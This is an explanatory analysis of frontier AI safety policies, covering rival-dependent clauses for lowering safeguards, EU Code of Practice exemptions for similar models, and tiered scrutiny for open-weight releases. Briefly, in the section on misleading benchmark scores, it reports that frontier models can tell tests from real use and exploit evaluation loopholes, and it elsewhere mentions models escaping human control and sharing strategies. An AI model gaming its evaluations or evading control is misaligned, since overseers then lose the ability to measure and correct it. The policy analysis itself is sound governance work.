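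Anthropic's own descriptions of the old policy don't quite agree. The 2026 policy describes it as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same, although the 2024 and 2025 versions contained a provision for the case where others did not. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a writer who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite argued that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The writer added that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

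Commenters on the post disputed how clear the warning had been. One cited an earlier description of such policies as commitments to have certain protections in place once a model has a certain ability, with delays if necessary. The commenter conceded that this did not explicitly promise that a company would pause alone, but thought it would be odd to infer an unstated exception for when other groups weren't delaying. A company that wants the option to relax its rules can avoid this kind of dispute by stating the exception next to the commitment, as OpenAI did.

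### Google DeepMind's changes of wording

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In the second version, from February 2025, the company wrote that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This was broader than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had written, because it did not mention a confirmed rival, a public announcement or a limit on the increase in risk.

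Google DeepMind removed the line in September 2025 but kept two related passages. In the first, it argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them, but it doesn't say it will stop applying them. The second covers security levels, which govern how well a company protects a model's weights from theft. Google DeepMind may adjust these if its model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is easier to get. Google DeepMind may also adjust the levels if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

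The change limited the dependence on rivals to one kind of protection, where it had previously applied to the framework's measures in general. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Williams and colleagues recorded the wording used by Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as of October 2025, and any of these companies may have changed it since.

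### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the case for lowering safeguards into three steps. A company must determine that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They found that the companies' frameworks don't explain how to carry out any of these steps.

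Companies have trouble determining whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, was uncertain about Opus 4, and explained at the time that models take longer to assess as they approach higher thresholds. A company that relies on published claims about a rival's closed model may overestimate what the model can do.

A company that runs its own tests on a rival's model is more likely to underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI tests its own models in versions that almost never refuse, with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. It can't normally get such a version of a competitor's closed model. An underestimate is the safer mistake, because the company will conclude that it has no grounds to relax its own rules.

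Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. OpenAI's framework counts monitoring and access limits as safeguards alongside refusals. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a rival's model learns that its refusals can fail, but not whether the rival would have noticed a real attacker and closed the account in time, or whether ordinary users have the same access as the tester. Williams and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has proposed methods for evaluating safeguards, but could not tell whether companies commonly use them.

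Total risk depends on whether attackers would switch to the rival's model and whether using both would help them. A company must also decide what counts as a "small" or "meaningful" increase, which safeguards to reduce, and how far it can reduce them without exceeding that amount. The answer will vary with the kind of risk. Williams and colleagues think that harms from the way AI changes institutions and incentives might grow with each additional risky model in use. They think risk is even less likely to stay the same for models that escape human control, since several such models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to contain.

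If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 51% of the time.

An open-weight rival model makes the first two steps much easier, because the company can test it directly and knows that any safeguards on it won't last. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months, so a company wanting to relax its own safeguards might often find a suitable open-weight rival fairly soon. It would then have to show only that total risk would not rise, which would still be hard because some attackers might not switch models.

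### Has any company used such a clause?

There seems to be no public record of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. Williams and colleagues' analysis of October 2025 describes no such case. OpenAI would have had to announce such a change, and it didn't need the clause to release gpt-oss, because it judged that model to be below High. Anthropic's statement that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" also suggests that it had not needed its own clause before it rewrote the policy.

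By contrast, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in late 2026 to work on safety and security, and accepted a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cited this as an example of the safety choices it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If OpenAI doesn't know this, it can't rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, at least in the areas that the statement covers. So OpenAI's own requirement to confirm this may be a considerable obstacle to using section 4.3.

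The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that rivals' models have had no influence. If a company's threshold depends on what is already available, a rival's release can keep the company's own model below that threshold without anyone invoking a clause. OpenAI's review of other deployments under section 4.2 could have a similar effect. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by rewriting its policy, and it could do so without first showing that a rival had crossed a threshold.

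### The race to the bottom

Williams and colleagues object mainly that these clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. If one company abandoned its safeguards, others could lower theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. This decline could be sudden, unlike the slow accumulation of small increases in risk. They think it is possible in such a competitive market unless a government or regulator intervenes.

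Companies face real competitive pressure because safeguards can use a lot of computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models, introduced after the Hugging Face breach, has a computing overhead of roughly 20%. A rival without such monitoring can use that computing power for something else.

OpenAI responds by promising to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Suppose company A's safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts, company B's stop 60%, and company C's stop 20%. Under OpenAI's rule, A and B could both fall to 21%. The rule stops companies from undercutting one another, so the industry's weakest safeguards get no weaker, but it lets the others fall almost to that level.

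The damage from this change depends on which models attackers use. If they all use C's model already, 80% of attempts get through both before and after the change. If they are split evenly among the three companies' models and never switch, the share that gets through rises from about 43% to 79%. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase would forbid the change in the second case. That condition therefore provides most of the protection, and it is also the hardest to check.

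The rule can also fail if a company misjudges its rival. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and A believes that B's safeguards stop 40% of attempts when they actually stop 60%. A lowers its own from 90% to 45%, thinking it is still ahead. A is now less protective than B, and B can cite A's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own to 46%. Both companies have tried to follow the rule, but the lowest level of protection has fallen from 60% to 45%. OpenAI's promise to share information could help correct this mistake if the information reaches someone who knows how B's safeguards work.

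Fortune reported that experts were split over OpenAI's April 2025 framework as a whole. Some praised the company for publishing it voluntarily and defining its risk categories more clearly, while others had concerns.

Companies also have selfish reasons to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its name after an incident. Lowering safeguards may weaken public trust. It may also increase legal liability, because a company that once protected against a danger will find it difficult to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. These reasons might discourage a company from using its clause even when all the conditions were met, though they are weaker if its competitors have already lowered their standards without consequences.

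Anthropic defends its 2026 policy by citing much the same fear as the objection. Williams and colleagues expect the least careful company to set the standard if others lower theirs to match, while Anthropic expects the least careful companies to set the pace if others stop to meet a higher standard. Both concerns can be justified, since a company can contribute to the decline by relaxing its safeguards and can lose its influence by pausing alone. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough. Until then, independent auditors or standards bodies might do some of this work on a voluntary basis.

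InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that such standards would remove the competitive disadvantage for companies that take more precautions. If the standards worked, companies would have much less reason to include a clause about careless rivals.

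Companies would first need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

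## Rules that ask less of a model because a similar one exists

A developer whose new model is close enough to one that evaluators have already examined may also be able to skip some tests, spend less on protecting the weights from theft, or publish them after a lighter review. Most of the rules in this section let a developer collect less evidence about whether a model is dangerous, so a developer that applies them wrongly may not find out. The clauses on careless rivals, by contrast, let a company weaken safeguards on a model it knows to be dangerous.

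### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The European Commission publishes a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter, one of three in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later.

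Under this chapter, a developer has lighter duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes this claim separately for each risk, so the same model might qualify for lighter duties on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

| Duty | What a developer normally does | What changes for a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Has independent evaluators test the model | The developer can do without them |
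| Outside access after release | Gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No access needed for the risk in question |
| Regular updates to the EU's AI Office | Updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | No six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publishing the model report | Publishes a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No summary needed |
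| Publishing the safety framework | Publishes a summary on the same condition | No summary needed if all the developer's models qualify |

Developers also don't need an external evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator. According to an online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers judge similarity partly by whether models perform comparably on benchmarks.

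The developer must still assess the model's risks in full before release, although it can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. It must conclude that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and explain to the AI Office why the reference model counts as safe and why the new one is similar enough. Similarity to another model can also add to a developer's work. For example, Samwald and colleagues list a serious incident involving a similar model as a reason to update a report.

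The AI Office can therefore check a claim of similarity, but outsiders may struggle to, because a developer that makes the claim can avoid giving independent evaluators access to the model or publishing a summary of its report. These are the main ways outsiders could discover that the two models were less alike than the developer thought.

### Weaker protection against theft

Commitment 6 of the Code requires developers to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A model that equals the best open-weight model is not exempt. Google DeepMind's rule on security levels is looser, since it can allow weaker security when a model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models.

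The reasoning behind both rules is sound, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still test the model and safeguard it against misuse by customers.

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, although a model that is worse at most tasks may still be better at the step where novices get stuck. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to interpret the rules according to their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a developer should claim the exemption only if the open-weight model is better in every dangerous area.

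The exemption will also cover more models over time. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a closed model that was at the frontier in January may qualify before the end of the year. Its developer could then stop applying the Code's protections while still selling the model.

### Models made from one already assessed

Developers often make a new model from an old one by fine-tuning it (training it further), distilling it (training another model, usually a smaller one, on its outputs) or quantizing it (storing its weights with less numerical precision). In a footnote to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that such models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". This applies only if OpenAI has already determined that the original model did not cross a High threshold and has no reason to believe the new one is significantly more capable.

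The exemption makes sense for quantized models, which are usually no more capable than the original. It is less safe for fine-tuned models, because further training can add ability in a narrow area. The effect is hard to predict. For example, OpenAI's further training of gpt-oss improved its abilities much more in biology than in hacking.

The framework covers distilled models and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI doesn't specify a minimum test for models it expects to be exempt. Without any testing, it would be unlikely to find a reason to believe that capability had increased.

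Two other parts of the framework limit the exemption. OpenAI must assess any significant change in how it deploys a model if the change makes its existing reports no longer reasonably applicable, and it gives publishing the weights as an example. The original model must also have been below High, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking in September 2026, can't serve as the original. OpenAI could still reuse Astra's safeguards for a smaller model distilled from it, and it expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

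The footnote still appeared to be in force at the beginning of December 2026, but OpenAI may drop it in its rewrite of the framework. Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs automated tests before deployment on every model that meets the legal definitions in California or the EU. A derived model that meets one of those definitions would therefore get some testing even if the footnote exempted it from further safeguards.

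### Waiting for a jump in ability

Anthropic's policies of October 2024 and May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. In August 2025 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, and ran only automated tests, which it described as voluntary.

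Anthropic measured the increase from the last model it had fully assessed, and that choice of baseline matters more than the exact factor. Suppose each release raises effective compute by 50%. By the fourth release, effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, so the developer must run a full assessment. If the developer measured from the previous release instead, the factor would be 1.5 every time and it would never have to run one. Its tests would then have the ratchet problem as well.

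A trigger of this kind can still miss a dangerous change. A model could have 3.9 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model without activating it, and general ability may not predict the ability to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic replaced these versions of the policy in February 2026, so the factor of four may no longer apply.

Tse and colleagues propose that developers of open-weight models retest a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or mode of release. Developers would retest only the parts affected, and they wouldn't have to estimate how much the model had improved before deciding whether to test it. But almost every new model involves at least one of these changes, so much would depend on which ones the developer considered material.

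### Scaling scrutiny to the closed frontier

These triggers are part of a framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in how demanding such rules are. Tse and colleagues recommend adjusting scrutiny according to how an open-weight model compares with the best closed ones.

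| Open-weight model's ability | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with the closed frontier | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the closed frontier | Simplified tests, with self-governance by the community and industry |

The proposal gives no figures for these levels, and it doesn't cover a model slightly below the frontier. Developers would also have to decide which abilities to compare. The monitoring requirement for the strongest models is hard to meet because developers can't observe what people do with downloaded weights, as Tse and colleagues themselves explain.

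The three levels determine how closely a developer examines a model, while a separate system of zones determines whether it can publish the weights. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full. It should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and it should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues also say that before any open-weight release, developers must test what an attacker could get from the model by retraining it.

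The more cautious thresholds for open-weight models also apply here, so an ability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous to release in an open-weight one.

### An open model level with its closed rivals

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is as capable as the best closed models and well ahead of every existing open-weight one. Suppose also that 60% of people using it with its refusals removed succeed at a safe stand-in for a harmful task.

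| Comparator | Success with the comparator | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rivals, safeguards removed | 60% | 0 points |
| Closed rivals as customers get them | 35% | 25 points |
| Best existing open-weight model, refusals removed | 30% | 30 points |
| Internet search only | 20% | 40 points |

Under the November proposal, the developer would find the new model about as capable as its closed rivals and run standardised tests. The developer wouldn't need the third-party audit that the proposal recommends for a model beyond the frontier. If the developer compared the model with the best open-weight one instead, it would find a large advance and have good reason to commission the audit.

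The developer would then have to decide which zone the model belonged in. Its rivals may be able to sell equally capable models only because their safeguards limit customers' success rate to 35%. A determined user can remove any safeguards from an open copy. The developer should therefore be much more cautious than its rivals, and the proposal's stricter thresholds for open-weight models could lead it to restrict the release. But it would make that decision with less evidence than an audit would have provided.

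To estimate what the release adds, the developer should compare its model with what attackers can already get. In the example, their best option is a closed model with its safeguards in place, so the release adds 25 points for an attacker who already uses one. The version without safeguards is the wrong comparison, because hardly anyone outside the rival companies can use it. If attackers could easily get around the rivals' safeguards, success with those models would be close to 60% and the release would add little. The developer would need evidence that attackers can do this, and a rival's safeguards are hard to assess from outside.

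Comparing the new model with the closed frontier is still useful because, if it exceeds the frontier, nobody has examined a model that capable before, and existing tests may miss some of its abilities. The developer could therefore make both comparisons and apply the stricter level of scrutiny. In the example, the model would get the most intensive testing and an audit.

This problem can arise even when an open-weight model doesn't match the frontier. A new open-weight model with a 45% success rate might count as well below the closed frontier and receive only simplified tests, even though it would raise success by 15 points over the best open-weight model and by 10 over the closed models that customers can use. Scrutiny could also fall without any change in the model's ability to help an attacker. If closed models improved to 90% before the developer released its 60% model, that model would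 fall from the middle level of scrutiny to the lowest.

Z.AI was more careful with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026. It cited the risk of misuse and had vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It planned to offer broader access through its own service next, then release the weights once it had completed safety evaluations. Yet Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by months in cybersecurity. A developer could argue that such a lag puts a model well below the frontier, and use the proposal to justify much less caution than Z.AI showed.

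### Putting tests where the novelty is

The case for such rules is that thorough testing is expensive and evaluators have limited time. In 2025, OpenAI said it could release better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, supported by occasional deeper studies. These can include laboratory trials, which would be wasteful to repeat for every small update.

Suppose a company has 1,200 hours of expert testing time a year and releases 4 flagship models and 20 minor variants. Dividing the time equally gives each model 50 hours, but limiting each variant to a 10-hour check leaves 250 hours for each flagship. Testers then have a much better chance of finding a new danger in the models most likely to have one.

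The short check is important because a variant can have an unexpected jump in dangerous ability. If each of the 20 variants independently has a 2% chance of such a jump, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one has made it. If the 10-hour check catches 70% of jumps, the chance of missing at least one is about 11%. Skipping the checks would save 200 hours but leave that chance at about one in three.

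Regulators have limited time too. The Code's drafters assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will exceed that threshold with models well behind the frontier. Lighter duties for those models would leave the AI Office more time for new ones.

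### When similar scores mislead

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks to judge how similar models are, but saturated tests or average scores can make different models look alike. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so models with the same score could still differ in ability.

Models with similar abilities may not have similar safeguards. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and standard tests often fail to detect this, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The same could happen when a developer fine-tunes its own model, so the developer should repeat its safeguard tests even when it has good reason to reuse earlier results from its ability tests.

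The reference model may not have had a thorough assessment. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Showing that a new model is no more capable than one of these would be little evidence that either was safe. OpenAI's exemption avoids part of this problem because it requires an earlier finding that the original model was below High. But if OpenAI underestimated the original model's capabilities, it could repeat the mistake with every model derived from it.

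Özcan and colleagues want the decision to open a model to depend on demonstrated safety, not precedent. They warn that one company can open a model after minimal evaluation when another would have considered it too dangerous to open. The more cautious company could then cite that model as an existing equivalent and open its own after a light review. Neither model would have had the full assessment that the cautious company had thought necessary.

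Developers could reduce these risks by fully assessing a random sample of the models that qualify for lighter testing. If the company with 20 variants chose two of them at random each year, each variant would have a 10% chance of selection. That is too low to catch most individual mistakes, but a large difference in a full assessment would show that the short check was unreliable. The company could then retest the other variants and correct its rule for judging similarity. For open-weight models, it would need to do this before publishing the weights.
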